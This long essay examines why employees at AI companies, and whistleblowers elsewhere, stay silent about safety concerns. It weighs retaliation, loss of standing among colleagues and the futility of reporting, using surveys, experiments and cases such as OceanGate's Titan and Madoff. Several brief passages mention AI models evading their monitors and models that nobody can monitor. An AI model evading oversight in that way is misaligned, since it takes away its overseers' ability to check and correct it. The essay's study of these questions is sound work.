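The later careers of the named signatories support that view less. AIWI reports that Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team. Two of the former OpenAI employees now work at Anthropic, and two others run research organisations. But the signatories are sought-after specialists, and most had already left the company they were criticising, so a junior employee without their reputation can't infer much about her own prospects from their experience.

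In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If true, this could break an SEC rule against impeding reports to the agency. The SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action, so the complaint remains an allegation. The whistleblowers were worried about dangerous AI, but they had to turn to a securities regulator because no equivalent existed for AI.

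### What has changed since 2024

Contracts now put less pressure on employees to stay silent. Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce those already signed. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The policy prohibits retaliation, and its current version confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI found weaknesses in the policy, including that the protection from retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that it is unclear how separate investigations are from the legal department and executives.

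Other companies have promised less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scores what they say publicly about whether confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can block safety reports. According to AIWI, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 in the January 2026 results, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored zero. A zero means the company has published no assurance that its agreements allow safety reports, and its contracts could be better or worse than the score suggests.

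Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, shows that the older kind of penalty is still in use. Meta obtained an order that stops her from disparaging the company. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said in 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily and must keep to it.

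In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute knew of no publicly reported retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic since that summer. This could mean that conditions had improved, but the subtle reprisals that employees say they expect are unlikely to be reported publicly. OpenAI's disputed dismissals followed in 2026. American companies also remain largely free to write new restrictions of the same kind, because the federal bill that would make many of them unenforceable has not passed.

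### Why people report despite the risk

In the surveys, reporting and retaliation rise together. If fear of retaliation were decisive, reporting should fall as retaliation rises. The share of American employees who reported the misconduct they saw increased from 69% in 2017 to 86% in 2020, while the retaliation rate went from 44% to 79%. Among the ten countries that the Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveyed in 2020, India had the highest rates of both reporting (97%) and retaliation (90%), and Russia had the lowest of both (64% and 41%).

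Public examples of harm don't always silence people either. Wilson and colleagues note that ten more employees made their concerns public after the death of Joshua Dean, another Boeing whistleblower. More than half of employees worldwide agreed that they could speak up without fear of retaliation, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (2023).

Defenders of the retaliation view can fairly reply that the retaliation rate in the surveys counts only people who reported. Where everyone expects punishment, the few who report may be those with a powerful friend or another job lined up, and few of them will suffer for it. The measured rate would then be low because fear had silenced the people most likely to be punished. In a more open workplace, people with less protection also report, and more of them face retaliation. Retaliation and reporting can therefore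 rise together even if fear still silences many people. Most reports in the surveys are probably also more routine than a warning that a company's main product is dangerous, so employees' willingness to make them is weak evidence that they would give such a warning.

Some whistleblowers who seem to have accepted the risk of retaliation may have misjudged it. George Galatis, an engineer who exposed problems at the power company Northeast Utilities, later said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't." Dyck and colleagues found many similar statements. Such cases are poor evidence that employees who expect heavy retaliation will report anyway.

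The reply reconciles the view with the survey figures but doesn't prove it. Retaliation is common enough, and the possible losses at AI companies are large enough, that some employees very likely keep quiet for fear of it. It is harder to say how many, because most behaviour that looks like fear of the employer has another possible explanation. For example, the four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in June 2024 did so after the company had promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. They could still have feared dismissal, but anonymity also hid their names from their colleagues, and some of them may have cared more about that.

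## The view that losing status among colleagues deters more than punishment

An employee who reports a concern can lose a great deal even if her employer does nothing to her. On the status view, people keep quiet mainly to stay respected and included by their colleagues, and they would feel the same pressure at a company that never punished anyone. Among the 30 famous whistleblowers, 47–77% stood to lose status by speaking out.

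The case for this view rests partly on how hard each loss is to replace. A sought-after researcher who loses her job can usually find another. She can't easily replace the dozen people whose opinion of her work matters to her, and she may meet them again wherever she goes next. The pressure also starts earlier than retaliation does. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking about a procedure breaks no rule, but it lets a colleague guess what you are considering. (It could also alert a manager, so the remark fits the retaliation view too.)

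An employee who raises safety concerns can lose status in several ways. Colleagues may label her disloyal or difficult, and people who have never met her may hear about it. Friends and collaborators may drop her. She may also lose informal influence if, for example, the launch team stops asking her opinion before it makes decisions.

### The label of someone who reports

In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2012) tested whether groups avoid people known to report. They had 192 students play a game for money in societies of 12, each split into four groups of three. In each of nine rounds, each student received a random number of points, stated a number to the group, and earned the number she stated. The other members saw both numbers. Any member could report the group, for no reward, and everyone who had overstated then lost three times the amount of the exaggeration, including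 the reporter if she had lied too.

After the third and sixth rounds, the computer removed one member from each full group. In half the societies, it put these students back into groups at random. In the other half, the remaining members voted on whether to admit them, and a single veto kept a candidate out of a group. Voters knew whether each candidate had reported anyone, whether she had paid a penalty for lying, and how much she had claimed on average.

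When a candidate had reported, voters used their veto 70% of the time, compared with 48% when the candidate hadn't. Even students who had never lied vetoed reporters more often. Voters were least likely to veto candidates with suspiciously high claims, doing so only 30% of the time. A unanimity rule makes moderate dislike much more damaging. If two members voted independently at these rates, their group would admit 27% of the candidates who had never reported but only 9% of those who had.

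The students were anonymous to one another, so friendship can't explain the vetoes. Money can explain some of them, because two members who were willing to lie could claim 225 points each by keeping a reporter out, whereas honest members of a full group averaged 150. The honest students' vetoes are more surprising. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that these students wanted to keep the option of lying later or disliked people who seemed "holier than thou", but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

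Colleagues at an AI company may have a similar financial motive, since many hold shares and a report that delays a launch could cost them money. But the lies in the game hurt nobody, and people may think better of a colleague who warns them about a real danger.

The experiment is less informative about whether the prospect of exclusion keeps witnesses quiet. Students who saw someone else lie reported it 32% of the time when the computer assigned the groups and 17% of the time when members voted. The share who never reported anyone rose from 28% to 53%. Reuben and Stephenson offer an explanation other than deterrence. More students lied in the voting societies, and a liar who reports also penalises herself. Voting also tended to separate honest students from liars, so the honest students had fewer lies to report. When they did see one, they seemed about as willing to report it as honest students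 in the other societies. Exclusion also cost money, since a student whom every group rejected earned nothing for three rounds and lost roughly $3.

The sorting may be the more worrying result for a company. In about a fifth of the groups in the voting societies, every member lied in every round after the first vote. Regrouping the same students at random would have produced such groups only 4% of the time. If teams prefer colleagues who won't report, they could end up with few people who would, even if nobody stays silent out of fear.

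### Loyalty to friends and colleagues

People are less willing to report someone they are close to. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 83 paid online workers how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 5.32 if the offender was a stranger, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close family member.

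They then ran two experiments, with 142 and 151 people, to see whether they could change these answers. Participants first wrote short essays arguing either that fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. The table gives their average willingness to report afterwards.

| Offender | First experiment, fairness essay | First experiment, loyalty essay | Second experiment, fairness essay | Second experiment, loyalty essay |
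|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 5.17 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 3.45 |

The essays barely affected how people would treat a stranger and had the most effect for friends and family. In the first experiment, participants could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The second made this harder by presenting the essay and the questions as separate studies, and an overall gap of 0.37 points remained, down from 0.51. Participants were very willing to report the stabbing whichever essay they had written, with averages of about 6 or more. A danger that everyone recognises as deadly might therefore override loyalty, but colleagues at an AI company often disagree about how dangerous a model is.

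When Waytz and colleagues asked 135 people to recall a time they could have reported someone they knew, those who had kept quiet rated loyalty 7.55 out of 10 as a reason and fairness 4.51. Those who had reported gave almost the opposite ratings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because loyalty is a more flattering explanation for silence than fear, and the rating questions didn't include fear. Readers who coded the written accounts found loyalty in 36 of the 74 stories of silence.

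The last experiment was closer to real reporting. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw shoddy work supposedly done by a previous worker. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing to report that worker and recommend blocking them from future studies than those who wrote about loyalty (4.36 versus 3.72 out of 7).

But nobody in this experiment could lose friends or standing by reporting, since no colleague would find out. The loyalty essay seems to have changed what people thought was right. In the engineer's inequality, this kind of loyalty lowers M, the moral burden of keeping quiet, and leaves S, the loss of status, unchanged. Anonymity would therefore help an engineer who thinks "this team will drop me" but do little for one who thinks "I owe this team my support".

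*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, it compares 1,764 who reported it to someone with authority and 1,312 who told nobody. Employees who worried more about loyalty were less likely to have reported. Each extra point on a four-point scale was associated with about 12% lower odds of reporting, which would lower an average employee's chance from 57% to 54%. Fear of reprisal predicted what employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether they had actually reported.

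This is probably the most useful result available for the view that colleagues matter more than punishment, but it has several problems. The loyalty effect became marginal once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Employees who put more weight on confidentiality and protection from reprisal were also less likely to have reported, so fear of punishment may have mattered too. Employees answered questions about these worries after they had decided whether to report. Those who reported and suffered for it might have come to fear reprisal more, which would hide any earlier deterrent effect.

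The loyalty score also mixes concern that a report might damage the employee's relationships with coworkers, which is close to loss of status, with concern that it might get someone into trouble or harm the agency's reputation. An online survey of American workers again linked loyalty to silence, but this doesn't show how much of the effect comes from employees protecting their own standing.

Another 601 federal employees had told only friends, relatives, coworkers or someone they didn't specify. Dungan and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because it was unclear whether they had blown the whistle. They are interesting for the status view because many of them were evidently willing to talk about the problem, but not to anyone who could act on it.

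### Influence from inside

An engineer who cares only about safety might still decide not to report. Suppose that if she keeps her good standing, she expects to advise on ten more launches and prevent 5 units of harm at each, on the same scale as the inequality. That is 50 units in total. With the earlier figures, a report has a 0.25 chance of preventing 100 units of harm, for an expected 25. If reporting would end her influence completely, she would expect to prevent more harm by keeping quiet.

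Losing influence differs from losing friends because the employees who feel it most also have the strongest motive to report. Concern about losing influence also lets an employee stay silent without thinking of herself as afraid or selfish.

This reasoning can justify silence at every launch, because there will nearly always be another one to influence. She may also overestimate how much influence she has. Her company gave the evaluation team four days when the team had asked for three weeks, which suggests that launch decisions don't depend much on what safety staff think. She could check this by listing the decisions she has changed in the past year, and if there are none, she has little influence to protect.

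Neither Reuben and Stephenson nor Waytz and colleagues measured this kind of loss, so the claim that it deters employees rests on reasoning. The claim is plausible, and the effect is probably strongest for senior safety staff, who have the most access to lose.

### Why retaliation law offers little help

Laws against retaliation restrict employers, so an employee who sues needs to point to something the company did, such as dismissing her, cutting her pay or moving her to another team.

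An employee whose colleagues exclude her often has nothing to challenge legally. Suppose six people stop asking an engineer to review their work after she raises a safety concern. None of them controls her pay, none has broken a rule, and each can say that someone else was the better reviewer. A court could restore a job or lost wages, but she has lost neither, and no court can order her colleagues to trust her again.

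The line between retaliation and colleagues' disapproval is less clear when managers are involved. A manager who tells the team to avoid an employee because she raised a concern is retaliating, and a company that knowingly tolerates harassment of her may be too. In a reply to comments on *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI mentions companies that move the person who complained to another team and leave those responsible where they are. She could at least challenge the move, since it is the employer's decision. But she would have to show why the company made it, and she would have little evidence if her colleagues had only grown cooler towards her.

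### A small field centred on San Francisco

Beri and Baker call the AI industry "relatively tight-knit" and think this may raise the social cost of reporting. They support this description with a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compared San Francisco to a college town for AI researchers, in which a "weirdly-small circle" works on the models by day and spends the weekend together. Aschenbrenner knew that circle well, but his description is one person's impression. It also fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, better than Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

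There is some firmer evidence that ties between colleagues extend beyond one office or employer. Anthropic employees discussed their worries in the group chat that Jacob Coxon's resignation made famous, and two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter now work at Anthropic. An employee who changes companies can therefore expect to meet people who know her from the last one, so her reputation could follow her. But the two signatories' careers suggest that a reputation for speaking out doesn't always do harm.

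The claim about references and collaborations is weaker. In a small field, a hiring manager may well ask a mutual friend about a candidate, and a researcher with a reputation for being difficult may find fewer co-authors. Beri and Baker offer no hiring or publication data to show that this happens to people who report. The drug-company insiders' accounts of blackballing are not a good substitute for that data, because blackballing by a former employer is retaliation rather than a loss of status among colleagues.

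Shared beliefs may add to the pressure to stay silent. Dawson (2025) argues in *Whistleblowing in Political Parties* that the conflict between fairness and loyalty is particularly acute for politicians. Many safety researchers also joined their company for a cause, so colleagues could see a report as a betrayal of the mission as well as the team. The comparison is only suggestive, because a researcher who believes in the mission might equally feel obliged by it to speak.

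AI companies also differ from the groups in the experiments. *Call on AI Companies* points out that research and engineering depend on discussion, and that staff routinely raise concerns with one another and with managers. Saying that a test was too short is part of an engineer's job. If colleagues penalise anyone for raising concerns, they probably penalise someone who takes a shared worry to outsiders or formally complains about a teammate more than someone who mentions a concern at lunch.

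### Dissenters who gained an audience

Some people have gained standing by dissenting. By mid-2025, about fifteen months after announcing his resignation from OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo had signed AIWI's campaign alongside the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Coxon's warning reached far more people than his group chat did. Whistleblowing also helped the careers of 17–30% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample. If dissent can bring admiration, employees may expect to lose little status or even gain some.

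Defenders of the status view reply that Kokotajlo and Coxon had left the group first. The admiration came largely from outsiders, and it doesn't show how their old teams would have treated them if they had stayed. The admiration was also hard to foresee, and an employee's decision depends on what she expects. Only one of the 30 whistleblowers seems to have expected to gain status.

Neel Nanda is a partial exception, since he signed the Right to Warn letter while still working at Google DeepMind. But the letter made general demands of AI companies and accused none of his colleagues, so signing it was a much smaller breach of loyalty than reporting a teammate's test results would have been.

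The reply also has a weakness, because an employee who resigns escapes her colleagues' daily disapproval and the threat of dismissal at the same time. People who wait until they have left to raise concerns could be avoiding either pressure.

Fear of the company alone is a weaker explanation for why the two former OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously. They no longer had jobs there to lose, and OpenAI had already made its promise about vested equity. They may not have believed the promise, or they may have worried about lawsuits or future employers. They could also still lose the respect of friends and former colleagues.

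## The view that employees stay silent because reports are ignored

An employee who has nothing to fear from her employer or colleagues may still keep quiet because she expects nobody to act on her report. On the futility view, this expectation deters more people than punishment or disapproval does. At least 40% of the 30 famous whistleblowers reported even though they expected nobody to act.

Protection from retaliation does little for an employee who has lost hope that her report will lead to action. With the earlier figures but no risk of retaliation, the engineer reports only if 100p + 10 is more than 15, so she must believe the chance of action is above 5%. Below that, reporting isn't worth the loss of status, even though she can't lose her job for it. If a small risk of retaliation remains, counting for 5 points against reporting, the chance has to be above 10%.

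Failed reports can also discourage employees who did not make them. Suppose ten engineers each think that one report in four gets results, and hold that belief about as firmly as if they had watched four reports themselves. They then hear of six more, none of which gets results. Each engineer's evidence now amounts to one success in ten reports, so her p falls from 25% to 10%. At that level, the small risk of retaliation is enough to deter all ten from reporting, including those who have never made a report.

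Retaliation also deters colleagues who see it, but someone has to carry it out, and it may be illegal. Ignoring a report takes no effort and often breaks no rule, and a busy manager can do it without meaning to. Colleagues probably also hear more about ignored reports than about reports that led to a fix, because a quiet fix looks like ordinary work, while someone whose report was ignored complains about it.

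### David Lochridge and the Titan

The American company OceanGate was building a carbon-fibre submersible, later named Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, began to doubt the project in 2016. According to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, he met "resistance all the way" when he raised problems.

In January 2018 OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, asked Lochridge to inspect the vessel, and Lochridge sent his report to senior managers. One of his main concerns was that the manufacturer had certified the viewport to only 1,000 metres, while OceanGate intended to take passengers to 4,000. On 19 January Rush and several others went through the report with him for two hours, and OceanGate fired him straight afterwards.

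Lochridge turned to OSHA, which was also handling John Barnett's complaint against Boeing. The dates below come from emails between OSHA and Lochridge and among OSHA staff (OSHA, 2018).

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Lochridge sends OSHA his inspection report and dismissal letter |
| 7 March | OSHA tells him that it will investigate his retaliation complaint and has notified the US Coast Guard |
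| 16 March | He learns that OceanGate plans to sue him; an investigator suspects the company is pressing him to settle |
| 22 April | He says OceanGate is threatening to accuse him of immigration fraud unless he pays it and drops the complaint |
| 30 June | He receives a court summons |
| 29 August | The investigator writes that he has "not started actively investigating" because older complaints come first |
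| 23 October | The investigator asks for a transcript of the January meeting |
| 24 November | Lochridge withdraws the complaint in return for an end to the lawsuit |

By 29 August the complaint was almost seven months old. Lochridge had just reminded the investigator that passengers knew nothing about the viewport, but the reply dealt only with the queue. OSHA had looked for a law that covered Lochridge and asked its lawyers about the lawsuit. But he had told OSHA in February that OceanGate's HR director had resigned over the same concerns and was willing to talk, and in late October the investigator was still planning interviews with the company's side.

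As with Barnett, OSHA handled only the retaliation complaint. It referred the safety concern to the Coast Guard. According to the BBC, OSHA's email went to a Coast Guard employee who had moved to a different job there, and the Coast Guard never received the complaint. Lochridge couldn't have known this, so as far as he could tell, the Coast Guard had his warning.

Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four others. In August 2025 Coast Guard investigators called the lack of a timely investigation a missed opportunity. They thought proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic plans, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. We can't be sure of that, partly because the hull Lochridge inspected wasn't the one that failed. It had cracked, and OceanGate replaced it in 2020.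 The Coast Guard also had little experience with submersibles, according to *OceanGate Titan*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. Still, Lochridge's objection that no independent body would certify the vessel applied to both hulls.

The case is weak evidence for the futility view because Lochridge didn't stay silent. He pursued the complaint for more than nine months and gave up only when the lawsuit had worn him and his wife down, which fits the retaliation view at least as well. The Coast Guard also found that OceanGate's firings left employees afraid for their careers. But OSHA's delay gave the lawsuit more time to wear Lochridge down, and he had told the agency that he couldn't afford to keep paying lawyers.

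Another OceanGate episode, which Aerossurance reproduces from the Coast Guard's report, is closer to pure futility. Rush chose to secure Titan's 3,500-pound front dome with four bolts instead of the 18 in the design because it took less time. The director of engineering objected, and Rush ignored the objection. During a 2021 expedition, the bolts sheared as the crew hoisted the vessel aboard, and the dome fell off, though nobody was hurt. An employee who saw Rush ignore the objection could have concluded that objecting was pointless, whether or not it was also risky.

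### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, concluded that Madoff could not be earning such steady returns by the method he claimed to use. He warned the SEC of this in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The 2005 warning listed about 30 red flags under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". Madoff went on taking investors' money until he confessed in December 2008.

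The SEC's Office of Inspector General then investigated why the warnings had failed. Its report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, completed in August 2009, found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff or his family had influenced the staff who dealt with his firm. The SEC also had enough information, because it had received detailed complaints over many years.

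The SEC examined Madoff's firm three times and investigated it twice. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, presented the inspector general's findings on these inquiries to the Senate banking committee. Inexperienced staff had kept the inquiries too narrow. When they caught Madoff in a contradiction, they tended to ask him about it and accept his answer. They never confirmed with independent firms that his trades had taken place. At one point two SEC offices were examining him, and one learned about the other from Madoff.

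Markopolos reached the right agency, which opened a file, but the people in charge of it didn't understand his analysis well enough to test it.

Markopolos worked outside Madoff's firm, so nobody there could fire him, and he kept writing despite repeated failure. His case shows that a good tip can be ignored, but it isn't evidence that failure silences employees. An insider whose reports failed as often would probably be more discouraged, because each new attempt would put her job at risk again.

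### What happens to a tip

These cases suggest breaking the engineer's p into steps. The right person has to receive her report, understand it, have the power to act on it and decide to do so. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 60%, 70% and 75%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, the overall chance is about 25%, the figure in the original example. It can be this low even if most people involved do their jobs reasonably well. Lochridge's warning failed at the first step and Markopolos's at the second.

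Large agencies also receive far more tips than they can investigate. The SEC received 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, or one for every 531 tips. This ratio doesn't measure neglect. The SEC says two people submitted more than 14,000 of the tips, and without those there was about one award for every 230.

Awards also tend to come years after the tips that earned them, so most of the 47 people probably reported in earlier years. The SEC pays only if a tip contributes to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions. A tip that leads to a smaller fine, or prompts a company to correct its accounts, earns nothing. Other tips are mistaken, repeat what investigators already know or fall outside the SEC's powers. A count of awards can't measure neglect because it doesn't show how many tips a qualified person read or how long that took.

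With this many tips, an agency has to sort them quickly so that investigators spend their time on the most promising. SEC staff may send a tip to investigators, add it to an existing case, refer it to another agency or close it.

Even competent triage misses good tips. Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips a year, 50 of which describe a real danger, and can investigate 100. Its staff pass on 80% of the real warnings and only 10% of the rest, so the investigators receive 135 tips, 40 of them real warnings. If they can't tell which are real, they will look into about 30 of the original 50. If the number of tips doubles and the office hires no one, the investigators will still look into about 30 real warnings, but out of 100, so the chance that they investigate any one of them falls from 60% to 30%.

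A campaign that persuades more employees to report could therefore make each report less likely to succeed. Beri and Baker recommend giving an AI whistleblower office enough staff and money to sort its tips, partly because handling tips well attracts more of them.

An office that sorts reports needs expert staff as well as money. A sorter who knew little about options trading could easily have taken Markopolos for a jealous competitor. One who knows little about AI might dismiss a report of a model evading its monitors as science fiction, or pass on every alarming transcript from a routine safety test. Sorters can make up for some missing expertise by questioning the reporter, and may learn in a day what would otherwise take weeks to work out. An office that accepts anonymous tips therefore needs a way to write back.

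### Who can act on a warning about an AI model

Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, raised concerns that the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. According to AIWI, he began with internal channels. In 2024 he went to the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features, and Jones still works there.

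Microsoft made changes after Jones's report but didn't withdraw the product. AIWI credits the changes to his decision to go public, but it didn't check this with Microsoft, which may already have planned some of them. His complaint was also unusually easy to verify, since anyone with access to the product could type in a prompt and look at the picture. An outsider couldn't check the engineer's concern that way.

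All six of AIWI's named cases led to some change at the company. Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla contributed to a recall of two million vehicles, and Jack Poulson's public criticism helped end Google's work on a censored search engine for China. These cases are good evidence against the idea that nobody ever acts on reports. But AIWI found them in public sources, where a report that changed nothing is less likely to appear, and it counts increased scrutiny as a change. Most of the six went outside the company only after internal channels had failed, so their success offers little encouragement to an employee who is willing to tell her manager but not anyone outside the company.

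An employee who wants to warn the government needs an office that can receive the warning, understand it and act on it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expected that no clear chain of command for handling such information would exist by default. They said officials might underuse or ignore critical warnings as a result, and proposed a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for AI disclosures.

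California has since built part of this. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public, and the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law. But the incidents are mostly harms that have already occurred, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model, and the engineer's shortened test isn't one of them. She could take her concern to the attorney general, whose office would need someone who could judge whether four days of testing was enough.

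The European Union comes closer to having all three abilities in one institution. In November 2025 its AI Office opened an online channel where insiders can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act and receive follow-up questions. The office has technical staff, and the Act lets it demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. But the channel is new, and employees still have to tie their concerns to a duty in the Act.

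In the United States, the FTC could pursue the engineer's company for misrepresenting its test results to customers, and the SEC could pursue it for misleading investors, but neither agency is responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models and would understand the engineer's evidence, but they can't order a company to hold a model back. In the four-step calculation, the body more likely to understand an employee's report is often less likely to act on it.

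### Reports that recipients rightly reject

Companies are sometimes right not to act on a report. The employee may have misread a test result or not know that another team has already fixed the problem. She may also be right about a risk that the company has good reason to accept. A developer that delayed a release whenever one employee objected might never release anything. Some of the 30 famous whistleblowers also seem to have had a grudge. Even Lochridge's claims needed checking. A government lawyer agreed that OceanGate's lawsuit could count as retaliation, but also wrote that the facts the company alleged gave them "some pause".

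The view that employees stay silent because reports are ignored must distinguish ignoring a report from declining to act on it. If reporting is futile only in the sense that employees don't get their way, there is no fault to correct. A recipient has considered a report properly if someone competent read it, checked its main claims against evidence that could have confirmed them, and gave a reason that answers those claims. If any of these steps is missing, the recipient has at least partly ignored the report.

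By this standard the Coast Guard ignored Lochridge's warning, although nobody there chose to. The SEC's staff read Markopolos's warnings and asked questions, but skipped the check that would have exposed Madoff. Rush spent two hours on Lochridge's inspection report, then told the meeting that Lochridge's idea of the correct approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. That disagreement was a reason to part with Lochridge, but it didn't address the claim that the viewport was certified for a quarter of the planned depth.

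People who report a concern can rarely apply this test because they don't see what the recipient did. Regulators keep investigations confidential, and a company may not want to share legal advice or another team's results. A long wait could mean that the recipient is investigating carefully or has forgotten the report. For most of 2018, Lochridge didn't know which was true of the Coast Guard.

Suppose recipients properly consider half of all reports and ignore the other half, and 30% of the reports they consider lead to a change that the reporter can see. Out of 100 reports, 15 produce a visible change and 85 don't. Recipients ignored 50 of those 85 and properly considered the other 35. If everyone who sees no change concludes that recipients ignored her report, about four in ten will be wrong.

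They will still lower their estimates of p, and so will the colleagues they tell. A short explanation from whoever made the decision would help an employee judge whether anyone had looked into her claims, and some laws now require companies to reply. A manager who rejects a report for good reasons but doesn't explain them may discourage the next report almost as much as one who never read the first.

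## The companies' view that dissent is welcome and only breaches of confidentiality are punished

AI companies deny that their employees are afraid to speak. They say staff argue about safety every day, can take serious concerns to an official channel, and lose their jobs only for misconduct such as leaking confidential information. OpenAI stated this view most fully on 9 October 2026, eight days after dismissing three safety researchers. In a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders described internal safety debates as "often spirited and highly critical". They promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

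Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the dismissed researchers. While Tomek Korbak still worked at OpenAI, he posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes both posts. After losing their jobs, the two men and Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, had little reason to flatter the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they still wrote that before the dismissals they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly."

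If the companies are right, the chance of retaliation (r in the engineer's inequality) is close to zero for anyone who uses an approved route. An employee can keep it low by following the rules, if she knows what they are.

An employee who isn't punished for dissent may still get no result. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress, citing The New York Times, said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If OpenAI didn't punish the two employees afterwards, the episode fits both the companies' view and the view that employees stay quiet because speaking up is futile.

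### The case for punishing leaks

A developer's lead over its competitors can depend on a few design ideas, which a competitor can start using as soon as it hears of them. A company that let staff share such ideas with any outsider they trusted would soon lose most of its secrets. Transformer described executives' fear that employees would release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing".

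AI companies face a real threat from insiders. On 13 October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. That same month, Anthropic agreed to give METR's evaluators "employee-like access" and told staff to share information with them, but excluded model architectures, which it said were at high risk of leaking.

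Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. After a news story in September about the design of the Astra model, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. If a design is both more powerful and harder to monitor, leaking it could spread the danger the leaker wanted to prevent.

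This argument justifies protecting designs, but an employee can describe many dangers without revealing a design. The engineer could tell a regulator how little time her evaluation team got, and no competitor could build anything with that information. Keeping the design secret is harder when the design itself is the danger, because a convincing warning then has to explain something about how the model works.

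OpenAI's security practices also make it less clear what employees could have been expected to know. Five people familiar with the company told reporters that staff had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. In August 2026, one of its executives moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. A company is entitled to tighten its rules late, but if OpenAI was doing so that summer, conduct that managers had tolerated in July could have become a serious offence by September.

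### What the published policies promise

OpenAI's published policy bans retaliation, but Transformer found it quite general, with little detail about protections for people who use it. The policy's assurance that employees may report to government agencies is valuable, but it doesn't cover reports to journalists or independent evaluators such as METR.

In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wanted to see whether the new policy would commit the company to publishing how often employees used its channels and what happened to their reports.

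The other large developers have disclosed less. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an undated comparison of six developers, lists only OpenAI's policy as public, though its entry for Anthropic may be out of date. AIWI reports that xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral disclose that they have a policy but not its contents. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing theirs.

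Trade secrets can't explain companies' reluctance to publish their whistleblowing policies, since these describe procedures and legal rights. Yet Koch told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. The company could have objected to how AIWI contacted its staff rather than to the request itself, but the letter is hard to reconcile with the view that companies generally welcome criticism.

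None of the six companies publishes data on outcomes, which would test their view better than their policies do. AIWI suggests figures such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints, and the share of reporters who later left. If 30% of the employees who reported a concern left within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, the company would need to explain the difference. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% already published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

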